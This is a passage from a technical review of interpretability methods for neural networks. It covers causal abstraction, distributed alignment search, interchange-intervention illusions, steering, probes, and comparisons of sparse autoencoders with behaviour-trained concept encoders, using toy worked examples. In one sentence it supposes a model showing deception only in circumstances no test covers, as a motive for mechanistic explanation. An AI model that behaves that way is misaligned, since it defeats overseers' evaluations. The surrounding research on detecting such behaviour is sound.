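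Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as follows. Let L be the network and H the high-level model. A map τ translates states of the network into values of the variables, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. For every permitted intervention i,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the high-level model and running that. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Showing that also requires a separate block of coordinates for each variable.

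Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation. If letters stand for objects, the answer is yes for AA BB and for AB CD, and no for AA BC. The obvious hypothesis is that the subject compares the objects in each pair and checks whether the results agree. In a network trained on the task, researchers couldn't find groups of neurons that matched the two comparisons, but they did find matches after rotating the space of activations.

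### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns such rotations. The analyst chooses a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. DAS then learns an orthogonal matrix W, which rotates the activations h into new coordinates Wh.

Each training step uses two inputs, a base and a source. The program runs the network on both, rotates their activations, and replaces the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's. It then rotates the result back and runs the remaining layers. Making the same swap in the high-level model gives the predicted answer. The loss is the cross-entropy between that prediction and the network's output, and training changes only the rotation matrix W. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the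 share of new swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to assign to each variable.

Here is one swap in full, for an imaginary network that performs the task with pairs. Let s be 1 if the first two objects match and −1 if they don't, and let t be the same for the second two. The correct answer is yes when s = t. Suppose one layer stores both comparisons mixed across two neurons:

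n₁ = (s + t)/√2 and n₂ = (s − t)/√2.

The base is AA BC, so s = 1, t = −1 and the neuron values are (0, √2). The source is DE FF, so s = −1, t = 1 and the neuron values are (0, −√2). The network outputs no for both. The hypothesis predicts that giving the base the source's value of t will change the output to yes, because both pairs will then count as matching.

1. The learned rotation computes (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and (n₁ − n₂)/√2, which gives (1, −1) for the base and (−1, 1) for the source.
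2. Replacing the base's second coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1).
3. Rotating back gives neuron values of (√2, 0).
4. These are the values the later layers would receive for AA FF, so they answer yes.

Since both original answers were no, the yes can't be a copy of either. Swapping single neurons would not have worked, because the first neuron is 0 for both inputs, and replacing the second turns the base into the source, for which the answer is no.

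A perfect alignment score doesn't rule out a finer structure. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports perfect alignments for two relations, simple equality and entailment between words. The part of the network that seemed to hold the entailment relation could be split into parts that held the identities of the words, but the equality relation didn't split this way.

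An imperfect score also needs interpreting. If a network gets one pair of shapes wrong, an analyst could add that exception to the high-level model and fit the network exactly. But Geiger and colleagues note that the simpler model may be the better explanation, because it lets the analyst say that the network wrongly treated two different shapes as the same, which the analyst can't say if the exception is part of the model.

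### Concepts nobody thought of

The main objection to all these methods is that people test only the concepts they have thought of and can label. No auditor had listed "internal conflict" before it appeared in the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) openly state their assumption that their list of concepts captures the key factors behind the output.

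One method for vision and control systems trains an extra network on top of the original one, in which information can reach the output only through concepts named in advance. For an aircraft that follows another, these concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. One loss pushes the separate contributions of the active concepts to add up to the expert's action, and another penalises inactive concepts that affect the output. If the aircraft's speed also mattered, no concept would represent it. But each concept is a vector, and only its length has to indicate whether the concept is present, so training could store the speed in the direction of the "climb" vector. The explanation would then attribute the effect of speed to climbing.

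Defenders of this view can reply that language models can now propose concepts quickly. An auditor can show a model several hundred inputs with their outputs, ask what might explain the differences, and have it write test texts for each suggestion. This makes it realistic to test 200 candidates, although some will seem to matter by chance and need retesting on new texts. The approach helps most with reasons that would occur to a well-read person. It is less clear that a person or a model would have proposed dates as a reason why Llama rates 9.11 as greater than 9.9.

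An auditor can at least check whether the list of named concepts is incomplete. If two texts agree on every named concept and the model still responds to them very differently, the list is missing a concept. The check doesn't identify that concept, but a dictionary or a method that learns concepts without names can supply a candidate for the auditor to name and test.

### Maps that fit almost any hypothesis

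DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex maps, which can make a wrong account of a network appear correct. Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit whose middle layer holds the result of a first comparison, s, and the answer, a, which is s × t, where t is the result of the second comparison. Each value is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The later layers only copy a. An analyst who believes that the middle layer holds s and t, and that the network compares them afterwards, can recode the layer as (s, s × a). Because s × s = 1, the second number equals t.

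For the same two inputs as before, the recoded layer is (1, −1) for the base and (−1, 1) for the source. The swap gives (1, 1), undoing the recoding gives s = 1 and a = 1, and the circuit copies a yes to its output. All such swaps succeed, even though the circuit finished the task before this layer. The only comparison after that happens in the analyst's map. DAS would not make this error, because no rotation can perform that multiplication.

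Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof requires a few other conditions, chiefly that different inputs always produce different activations and that some activations at each layer lead to each possible output. Roughly, a swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. The map can send that combination to whatever activations yield the predicted answer, so it can work like a lookup table.

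The experiments go further than the theorem, because the fit was often excellent even in networks that couldn't do the task. In one, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothesis was that the model stores the order of the names in a single variable and uses it to choose the answer. With a flexible neural network as the map, swaps succeeded perfectly even in Pythia models with random weights. But a third algorithm for the task with pairs, which copies the first object and computes everything else in one step, fit poorly in practice. Its accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every map, perhaps because the maps were still too small.

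One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the success of a linear map rose with the model's skill during training, while the most flexible map was almost perfect from the start. The linear map's success therefore depends on what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but say they can't justify it formally, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself. A linear map would also miss any variable that a model stores non-linearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches, by combining causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the analyst was looking for. With a somewhat more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

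Another reply is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps succeeded on test sentences that used the same names as the training sentences, but largely failed when the names were new. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that such claims should be judged in the context of generalisation and prediction. In the income example, an analyst could learn the map for gender from accountants and lecturers and test it on other middle-income occupations. Repeating the search on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the score the map can produce when the model has learned nothing.

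## What evidence makes an explanation faithful

Researchers who disagree about where concepts should come from often also disagree about what would prove an explanation right. In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels taken from Judea Pearl's work on causal claims.

### Three kinds of question

Suppose a model answers polite messages courteously and rude ones curtly, and a researcher wants to know whether the politeness of the message explains the tone of the reply.

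Probes test for association, which here means whether something in the activations goes along with the tone. Joshi and colleagues imagine a linear probe that predicts sentiment from the activations at layer 12 with 92 percent accuracy. This result would justify saying that sentiment can be decoded from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes it.

In an intervention, a researcher changes the activations and checks whether the tone changes. If it does, the researcher can say that changing the activations has this effect on the prompts tested, but not that the changed part is the only mechanism or that the effect will carry over to other prompts.

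A counterfactual question concerns one particular message. If the model gave that message a courteous reply, would the reply have been curt had the model represented the message as rude? Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: work out from the observed run what should stay fixed, change the variable, and recompute the outcome. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step.

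A researcher can record a language model's whole computation and repeat it exactly, including the random choices. Rerunning it with one vector replaced therefore shows what the model would have written with that vector. But the rerun doesn't show that the new vector means "the same message, only rude", since activations copied from a rude message may also carry its topic or length. The effect of changing only the politeness is therefore harder to compute than the effect of replacing the vector. According to Joshi and colleagues, it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

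The difference between the first two levels can be large. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, compared the features that raise a toxicity probe's score in Gemma-2-2B with the features that raise the score of the next token. Removing the features that raised only the probe score lowered its average from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely token. Removing those that raised only the token score changed the token every time but left the average probe score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features specific to the probe changed the token in 25 percent of cases.

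The second result is less surprising because the method had selected those features for their effect on that token. The test also measures only the next token, so the toxicity features could still affect later parts of the reply. The result does show that a model can detect toxic content in a quotation without that information affecting the next token.

### Two pathways to a courteous reply

A toy model helps to separate sufficiency, necessity and uniqueness. Let A be 1 if the message contains "please" and 0 if it doesn't, and let B be the same for an expression of thanks. The later layers add the two numbers and give a courteous reply with probability

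P = 1 / (1 + e^−(4A + 4B − k)).

With k = 2, one courtesy in the message is enough for a courteous reply. With k = 6, the model needs both.

| Message and intervention | P when k = 2 | P when k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No courtesies, unchanged | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| No courtesies, A switched on | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Both courtesies, unchanged | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| Both courtesies, A switched off | 0.88 | 0.12 |
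| Both courtesies, A and B switched off | 0.12 | 0.002 |

When k = 2, switching A on in a rude message raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88, so A is sufficient. But switching A off in a message with both courtesies leaves the probability at 0.88, because B is enough to keep it there, so A is not necessary for that reply. In a message with "please" but no thanks, switching A off would lower the probability to 0.12, so whether a component is necessary can depend on the message.

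When k = 6, the results are reversed. A is necessary for the courteous reply, but switching on A alone in a rude message has little effect.

Neither test shows that A is unique, because in both versions B passes every test that A passes. A researcher who studied A first might call it "the politeness mechanism" and never look for B. To justify "the", they would have to name the rival components they considered and rule them out. Joshi and colleagues find that authors often draw this stronger conclusion from patching experiments. Like Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), they recommend both restoring a component in a run where the behaviour is missing and damaging it in a run where the behaviour is present. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) likewise treats adding a feature where it is inactive and removing it where it is active as tests of two different claims.

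### Steering with a direction the model does not use

The model could also have a third number, C, which is zero for every ordinary message, with later layers that add 4C to the total. Setting C to 1 in the k = 2 model would raise the probability of a courteous reply to a rude message from 0.12 to 0.88, exactly as A does. A researcher could use C to control the tone reliably, but an explanation of the model's courtesy that mentioned C would be wrong because no ordinary reply depends on it.

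Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can control a behaviour. To argue that the model also uses the direction, Joshi and colleagues suggest checking that the effect carries over to other kinds of prompt, that it is specific to the concept, and that it combines with the rest of the computation as a causal model predicts. In the toy model, we could rule out C more simply by checking whether it varies with the politeness of real messages, which it never does.

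Failed steering is hard to interpret too. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure how far a small step v along a direction raises the total probability of the tokens that express a concept. They show that the change is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

J converts a change in the activations into changes in the token scores. The list r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. In both the standard deviations σ and the correlation, each token counts in proportion to its current probability.

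The first factor, capacity, is large if the later layers respond to the step at all. The second, responsiveness, depends only on the context. If the concept's tokens currently have total probability p, responsiveness equals √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is one half and about 0.1 when p is 1 percent. The same step therefore has about a fifth of the effect where a courteous reply was already unlikely. The last factor, alignment, is positive if the step favours the concept's tokens over others and negative if it favours the others.

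Across four families of language models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. With low alignment, the effect could reverse, so that a "politeness" direction made polite words less likely. Capacity was concentrated in a small part of the activation space, which varied with the context. The median number of effective directions was between 23 and 47, depending on the model. When Shafran and Geva trained probes only within the directions to which the output was most sensitive, steering improved by 17 to 118 percent, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3 percent. Evidently, many directions detect a concept about equally well but differ greatly in their effect on the output, so a researcher can't choose among them by detection accuracy.

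### Swaps that activate an idle pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, argues that swapping part of the activations between two inputs can create an illusion, whether the swap covers one direction or several. This can happen even though the inserted values come from a real input, which makes swapping look safer than steering. Distributed alignment search relies on such swaps and learns which directions to swap.

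The toy model can reproduce the problem. Suppose one component of the network holds C and another number, D, while A and B bypass it. D is 1 for polite messages and 0 for rude ones, so a probe could decode politeness from it perfectly, but no later layer uses D. The values (C, D) are (0, 0) for a rude message and (0, 1) for a polite one. We then copy the polite message's position along the diagonal direction, which has equal parts of C and D, into the run on the rude message.

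1. The positions along the diagonal are 0 for the rude message and 1/√2 for the polite one.
2. Moving the rude message by 1/√2 along the diagonal changes (C, D) from (0, 0) to (½, ½).
3. The later layers read C = ½, which raises the probability of a courteous reply from 0.12 to 0.50.

The swap uses the inert record in D to push C to a value that no ordinary message produces. It therefore doesn't show that this component passes politeness on to the reply, although it appears to. Swapping either C or D alone changes nothing, and replacing the whole component with its state for the polite message also leaves the probability at 0.12.

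A method that searches for successful swaps may well find such a direction. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a common shortcut in which researchers learn only the few directions assigned to the variable instead of the full rotation. Training optimizes those directions to produce the predicted answer, regardless of the pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject this characterisation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the test can rule out explanations that its proposers would accept. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated distributed alignment search.

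Researchers can check for the problem without settling the definition. If swapping part of a component has an effect but swapping the whole component has none, the part may be working through an idle pathway. This is only a warning sign, because something else in the component could be cancelling a real effect. Researchers can also check whether the swapped activations resemble any that ordinary inputs produce.

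*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that interchange intervention accuracy, a score based on swaps, also assumes that different variables occupy separate activations. When concepts share activations, as they do in superposition, swapping one may disturb another.

### Coordinates that fit equally well

Even flawless interventions leave open how to divide the activations into concepts. The difficulty begins with reconstruction. For an autoencoder with encoder r and decoder q, the reconstruction error is

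‖h − q(r(h))‖².

A second autoencoder can apply any invertible operation, such as a rotation, to the first one's coordinates after the encoder and undo it before the decoder. The two operations cancel, so the reconstruction and its error are the same, but the new coordinates may all be mixtures of the original ones. Low reconstruction error therefore can't show that the first coordinate represents "please" rather than a blend of "please" and "thanks".

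In the toy model, rotating A and B by 45 degrees gives

s = (A + B)/√2 and t = (A − B)/√2.

A message with both courtesies has A = B = 1, which is equivalent to s = 1.41 and t = 0. Setting s to zero turns both courtesies off and lowers the probability of a courteous reply from 0.998 to 0.12 in the k = 2 model. So s is necessary for that reply, although neither A nor B is necessary on its own. One researcher could report two redundant pathways and another could report a single variable for general courtesy, and both would correctly predict the effect of every intervention. The later layers depend only on the sum of A and B, which favours s, but A and B are easier to connect to the words in the message.

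The data and assumptions identify the concepts if they rule out all such remixing, leaving only harmless changes of order and scale. A sparsity penalty can help to choose between sets of concepts, but the result depends on the data, so it can change even if the language model does not. The absolute values of A and B add up to 1 for a message with one courtesy and 2 for a message with both, while those of s and t add up to about 1.41 for either message. The average penalty would therefore be lower for A and B than for s and t only if fewer than about 41 percent of the polite messages contained both courtesies.

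The ambiguity extends beyond rotations. Squires and Ravikumar describe observations that are half u and half v. On one account, concept a is present three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest. Concept b is present the other quarter of the time and always produces v. On the other account, concepts c and d are equally common, and c always produces u and d always produces v. Both accounts fit the data perfectly, but on the first, an observation of v is equally likely to come from a or b, while on the second it must come from d.

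Politeness and formality can look alike until the researcher has texts in which one changes without the other. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near them.

Unique concepts may still have no effect on the output, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge for sparse shift autoencoders. Rountree and colleagues found an example in their aircraft-control experiments. Two of the four named concepts were active at any time and should have accounted for nearly all of the effect on the controls. In a model called iVAE, which had a perfect disentanglement score of 1.000, they accounted for only 47.6 percent, close to the 50 percent that an even spread over all four would have given. The size of the effect may differ in language models, since this was a small control task, but one example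 is enough to show that disentanglement does not imply use.

### Placebos and other controls

A method that assigns an effect to every concept on a list will assign one to irrelevant concepts too. One way to test such a method is to add a placebo, a concept that should not affect the output, as Rountree and colleagues do in one variant of their aircraft experiment. In the politeness example, a researcher could add "the message has an even number of letters". If the method rated this as highly as "please", its ratings would mean little.

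An arbitrary placebo, such as an even number of letters, would not catch every error. A method that confuses correlation with influence would reject it and still accept the number D in the toy model, which follows politeness perfectly but has no effect. A stricter test would use a placebo that is correlated with the real concept but has no effect on the reply. Researchers rarely know of such a placebo in a real model in advance, but they can train a small network to contain one.

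*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes a similar point about other kinds of evidence. Comparing a component with random components of equal importance doesn't show whether a patch works only because of the particular input that supplied the activations, and varying that input doesn't show whether a decodable direction has any effect. The experimenters found each problem with a control they had specified before seeing the relevant data.

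When an ablation shows no effect, the experimenter also needs to know that the test could have detected one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a test, run on Pythia-160M, of whether removing a feature harms the prediction of its concept's token more than that of other tokens. As a positive control, the experimenters removed a direction chosen for its influence on the concept's token. The test detected this removal for all 110 features checked at layer 8 but for only 79 percent of the 94 checked at layer 4. A feature with no measured effect at layer 4 may therefore have an effect that the test missed.

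Another 191 features could not be tested because their concepts occurred too rarely in the test text. Of these, 118 shared one concept, the token "send" in "Townsend", which appeared in only one article in an earlier portion of the data. Counting the features that pass a test can mislead if many of them stand for one word in one document.

### What each family of methods still has to show

These standards apply differently to each method, because training already secures some of the evidence. The middle column below assumes that training succeeds.

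| Method | What training or construction secures | What researchers must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The concept can be decoded from activations like those in the data | Changing the direction changes the output |
| General dictionary (SAE) | A few features approximately rebuild the activations | The features reappear after retraining, their labels are right, and removing them changes the behaviour |
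| Concepts trained on the output (HI-Concept, ClassifSAE) | The concepts together predict most of the model's answers on one task | Removing a concept from the original activations, and not only from the reconstruction, changes the answer |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | The concepts help a second network to predict text and answer questions | The model under study uses the concepts that the decoder names |
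| Causal differentiating concepts | The concepts are unique up to order and scale, if the assumptions hold | The assumptions hold, and changing the concept inside the model moves the output to the other class |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | The same uniqueness, for concepts that vary between the paired texts | The assumptions hold, and the directions affect the behaviour in question |
| Rewritten or matched texts | A measured difference in output between two texts | The texts differ only in the named concept |
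| Distributed alignment search | Swaps produce the predicted answers on the training pairs | Swaps work on new kinds of input, fail in a network with random weights, and don't rely on an idle pathway |

Only two methods, rewriting a text and distributed alignment search, include an intervention on the language model's own input or activations. HI-Concept intervenes during training, but on its own reconstruction. For the other methods, the intervention is a separate experiment that researchers can run after training but sometimes omit.

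### How often wording goes beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often authors claim more than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and assigned each claim two levels, one for the method and one for the wording. "Predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5 percent) were worded at a higher level than their method. Of these, 76 were one level too high, typically because they presented patching results as the discovery of "the circuit". The other 23 were two levels too high, typically because they reported probing results as what the model "encodes".

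The figure is uncertain because language models annotated the claims and often disagreed. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main labels under human oversight, and seven models, including Opus 4.5, repeated the classification. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.66 on the level of the method and 0.56 on the level of the wording. The second score is below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the wording of only 34 percent of the claims. Agreement on how confident to be was 0.11, barely above chance. The share of claims with overly strong wording ranged from 34 to 66 percent depending on the model, and was 42 percent for Opus 4.5 with a fixed prompt.

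The share also depends on what "encodes" means. Many researchers use it to mean that a probe can decode something, and the same paper's checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase, the share fell to 47 percent. They present the review as a measure of how readers could misunderstand the literature, not of how many findings are wrong. It's useful for that purpose, since a reader who takes "encodes" literally will expect an intervention to work.

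### Whether usefulness is enough

Some researchers think these are the wrong criteria. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Nanda and colleagues, proposes choosing tasks where success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, and judging methods by how well they do on those tasks. In the politeness example, a pragmatist might ask whether the method helps an engineer stop the model being curt with rude customers and, if it does, care little whether A and B are more fundamental than s and t. The proposal is partly a reaction to measures such as reconstruction error and sparsity, on which a dictionary can score very well without helping with any task.

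Joshi and colleagues agree about those measures, but reply that success on a test task is informative only if what the method found also matters outside that task. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), whose probes built on SAE features failed when the data changed. On their account, several sets of features fit the training data equally well, and the test did not identify the set that would generalise. An engineer who knew the assumptions behind a method would know which change in the data to worry about.

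A pragmatist can answer that engineers should test on more varied data. That works when they can collect examples of the situations that matter, as a customer-service team probably can. It works less well for a rare behaviour that nobody has observed yet, such as deception that appears only in circumstances no test covers. Extending the test results to those circumstances requires some other justification, and an explanation of the mechanism is one of the few candidates.

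The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. Joshi and colleagues accept that different uses need different degrees of certainty about the concepts. A classifier can work with any linear remixing of them, steering may need only the right group of directions, and editing a single fact requires the individual coordinate. They also accept that extensive testing partly addresses reliability in deployment, and they have not yet tested whether their framework can predict failures before they happen.

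## Whether behaviour-trained concepts recover true causes better than dictionary features

To test whether a method finds the concepts behind a behaviour, researchers need a case where they already know those concepts, and such cases are mostly artificial. Goyal and colleagues built several and compared their method with public SAEs on one of them, which is the most direct test of the two approaches so far. Other comparisons use real model outputs, so they rely on indirect measures, such as how many answers change when an experimenter removes a concept.

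### Four scores for a known answer

Goyal and colleagues use three scores that Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, plus a correlation score. The three start from a table of importances, R_ij, which record how much learned feature i helps to predict true factor j. Dividing each row by its total gives the shares P_ij, and the disentanglement of feature i is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij,

where K is the number of factors. A feature that helps to predict only one factor scores 1, and a feature that helps equally with all of them scores 0. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to the more important features.

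Completeness applies the same formula to the columns of the table. It is 1 when each factor is captured by a single feature, and it falls when several features share a factor. A dictionary with separate features for lawyers, doctors and dentists could be perfectly disentangled but incomplete. Informativeness measures how well all the features together predict the factors.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between factors and learned features, with each factor paired with a different feature to make that average as high as possible. It can be fairly high even when the features thoroughly mix the concepts. For example, the encoder whose two outputs are the sum and the difference of gender and income has an informativeness of 1, because both concepts can be worked out from the two outputs, and a disentanglement of 0. But if gender and income are independent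 and have equal variance, its MCC is still 0.71, because each output correlates with both concepts.

### Synthetic factors

In the first experiment, Goyal and colleagues drew two or three factors from normal distributions and assigned behaviour classes to satisfy their own sparsity assumption. They turned the factors into observations with fixed formulas. The easiest set used weighted sums, such as 2z₁ + z₂. Another used squares and sines, with each observation depending on one factor. In the hardest set, most observations mixed the factors non-linearly, with terms such as z₁z₂³. They used a small autoencoder in place of the language model.

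Across the six combinations, the full method scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on disentanglement. Without the contrastive loss, which is based on one-concept differences between classes, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.54. Informativeness was almost always 1.0 with or without it. The baselines without this loss therefore kept the information about the factors but mixed the factors together, as the theory predicts for an encoder trained only on the prediction loss.

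In the hardest three-factor case, the MCC was similar with and without the contrastive loss (0.89 and 0.86), but the disentanglement scores were far apart (0.89 and 0.54), so it helps to report more than one score.

Goyal and colleagues tested for statistical significance by dividing the test data into five parts. This guards against a lucky choice of test examples, but it doesn't measure how much the scores would vary if someone retrained the encoder from a different starting point.

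### Real biographies, simulated answers

The second experiment used 20,000 biographies from BiasBios. Goyal and colleagues divided the occupations into three income levels by men's median pay in US Department of Labor statistics. For example, nurses and accountants were in the middle level, and paralegals and painters in the lowest. The simulated answers followed the four-class pattern of the running example.

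The encoders were trained on the activations of DistilBERT (66 million parameters), Alibaba's Qwen-7B, and Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline in the table was trained to reconstruct the input and predict the class, but without a contrastive loss.

| Model | Training | MCC | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | baseline | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| DistilBERT | full method | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
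| Qwen-7B | baseline | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-7B | full method | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | baseline | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | full method | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

These figures and the SAE figures below come from the version under review for NeurIPS, which published the work of Goyal and colleagues in 2025.

If both learned coordinates separate gender from income equally well, a disentanglement score of 0.05 means each coordinate's importance is split about 63 to 37 between the two factors, and a score of 0.86 means a split of about 98 to 2. So the contrastive loss turned two blends into one coordinate that is nearly all gender and one that is nearly all income.

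### The same biographies with LlamaScope

Goyal and colleagues compared the encoder with SAEs from LlamaScope, a public collection that He and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B in 2024. Goyal and colleagues tested 64 of these SAEs, two for each of the model's 32 layers, one with about 32,000 features and the other with about 128,000. The encoder had only two outputs to compare with gender and income, but each SAE had thousands of features, so they tried several rules for selecting which features to compare. For each rule, the table gives the highest disentanglement reached at any layer and the informativeness at that layer.

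| Features compared | Disentanglement, 32,000 features | Informativeness | Disentanglement, 128,000 features | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| The two most predictive of the behaviour class | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| The most predictive feature for each true factor | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The second rule is closest to what an analyst could do in practice, since it needs only the behaviour labels. Its score at the best layer greatly overstates its usual performance. Across all layers of the smaller dictionary, disentanglement under this rule averaged 0.08. The last rule chooses features using the true gender and income labels, so it gives an upper bound for the SAEs. Even under this rule, no SAE reached the trained encoder's score of 0.86.

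Goyal and colleagues also used as many of the most predictive features as were needed to reach an informativeness of 0.95. Disentanglement then averaged 0.41 and never exceeded 0.46.

The best pair of SAE features scored 0.76 on disentanglement, not far below the encoder. That score corresponds to a split of about 96 to 4, compared with 98 to 2 for the encoder. The gap in informativeness was larger, with 0.62 for the SAE pair and 0.98 for the encoder. A different encoder, trained only to reconstruct Llama's activations from two numbers, had an informativeness of 0.49, only a little below the SAE pair, and its two numbers were almost uncorrelated with gender and income.

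Goyal and colleagues suggest that SAE features are finer than the true concepts, and income level is a good example. Nurses and accountants belong together here only because of what they earn. An SAE trained to reconstruct ordinary text is unlikely to learn a single feature for occupations in the middle third of male median pay, but the behaviour labels group occupations this way. An analyst could add up the features for lawyers, doctors and so on and treat the sum as one concept, but none of the selection rules allows this.

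Fine-grained features should lower completeness more than disentanglement, though, since a "lawyer" feature is still about occupation. The low disentanglement of the larger sets therefore needs another explanation. It may arise because gender and occupation are correlated in real biographies. Most nurses are women, so a "nurse" feature helps predict both factors even if it responds only to occupation.

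The result for gender is more surprising, because a feature for "she" and "her" is among the first one would expect in a dictionary. If informativeness is the average accuracy on the two factors, a feature that identified gender perfectly, paired with random guesses among the three income levels, would score about 0.67, but the ceiling pair scored less. Part of the reason may be that a pronoun feature is active only on the pronouns, so its score depends on how the experimenter combines its activations at up to 1,024 token positions into one number for the biography.

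A low MCC may not be a general property of SAEs. The two LlamaScope features that best predicted the behaviour class had an MCC of 0.51. Gemma Scope's features scored 0.74 on the same dataset in the tests of sparse shift autoencoders, but those tests used a different language model and a different rule for selecting features.

### What the biography test favours

The simulated answers satisfy the assumptions of the method under test. If the effect of gender had reversed with income level, the encoder's guarantees would not have applied, while the SAEs would have done no worse. The experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold for real behaviours.

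The answers also didn't come from the language models, so the scores show that the encoder can find two properties of a text in a model's activations when it has labels that depend on both. This is an achievement, since the labels don't name either property, but it concerns what the activations encode rather than what causes the models' behaviour. DistilBERT got the highest score of the three, although it isn't built to answer questions in words.

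Finally, the encoder received more supervision than the SAEs. It learned from about 14,000 labelled biographies (70 percent of the data), while the SAEs were trained without the labels, which were used only to choose among their features. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the comparison, and argue that a method aimed at one behaviour may still be more valuable in some settings. Tuning the encoder with the true concept labels gave it a further advantage.

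A fairer experiment would fine-tune a language model to give the simulated answers, so that gender and income level were causes of its behaviour. The comparison could include a small classifier trained on SAE features with the same behaviour labels. Researchers could then score each method by changing its "gender" concept inside the model and checking whether accountants, and only accountants, moved to another class.

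### The same SAE with and without the model's labels

Le Bail and colleagues made a more closely controlled comparison. They trained an ordinary Top-K SAE and ClassifSAE, their version with a built-in classifier that learns to reproduce the language model's labels, on the same activations and took 20 concepts from each. The ordinary SAE was trained only on the texts of the classification task, so the comparison is less relevant to general dictionaries such as LlamaScope, but it better isolates what the model's labels add.

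The table gives averages over four classification tasks for the two measures used in the comparison with HI-Concept. The first is how often switching off a concept changes the label. The second is how similar in meaning the texts that activate the concept are, shown here on a standardised scale.

| Model | Labels changed, ordinary SAE | Labels changed, ClassifSAE | Similarity, ordinary SAE | Similarity, ClassifSAE |
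|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.0% | 9.9% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 3.4% | 14.0% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.0% | 14.5% | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.3% | 14.9% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| GPT-J | 9.0% | 12.0% | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 11.6% | 11.3% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.0% | 17.6% | 0.07 | 0.37 |

On the four smallest models, ClassifSAE's concepts changed 3.5 to 7 times as many labels as the ordinary SAE's. The lead shrank as model size increased, and on Mistral the ordinary SAE was very slightly ahead. On large models, training on the model's labels therefore seems to add little causal effect.

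That reading is probably too harsh on ClassifSAE. In the two largest models, the average concept from the ordinary SAE was active on more than 40 percent of the texts, compared with about 10 percent for ClassifSAE. On a task with two labels, a concept active on nearly half of the texts may mostly duplicate one label. The ordinary SAE also reproduced only 88.9 percent of Llama's predictions, compared with 96.4 percent for ClassifSAE.

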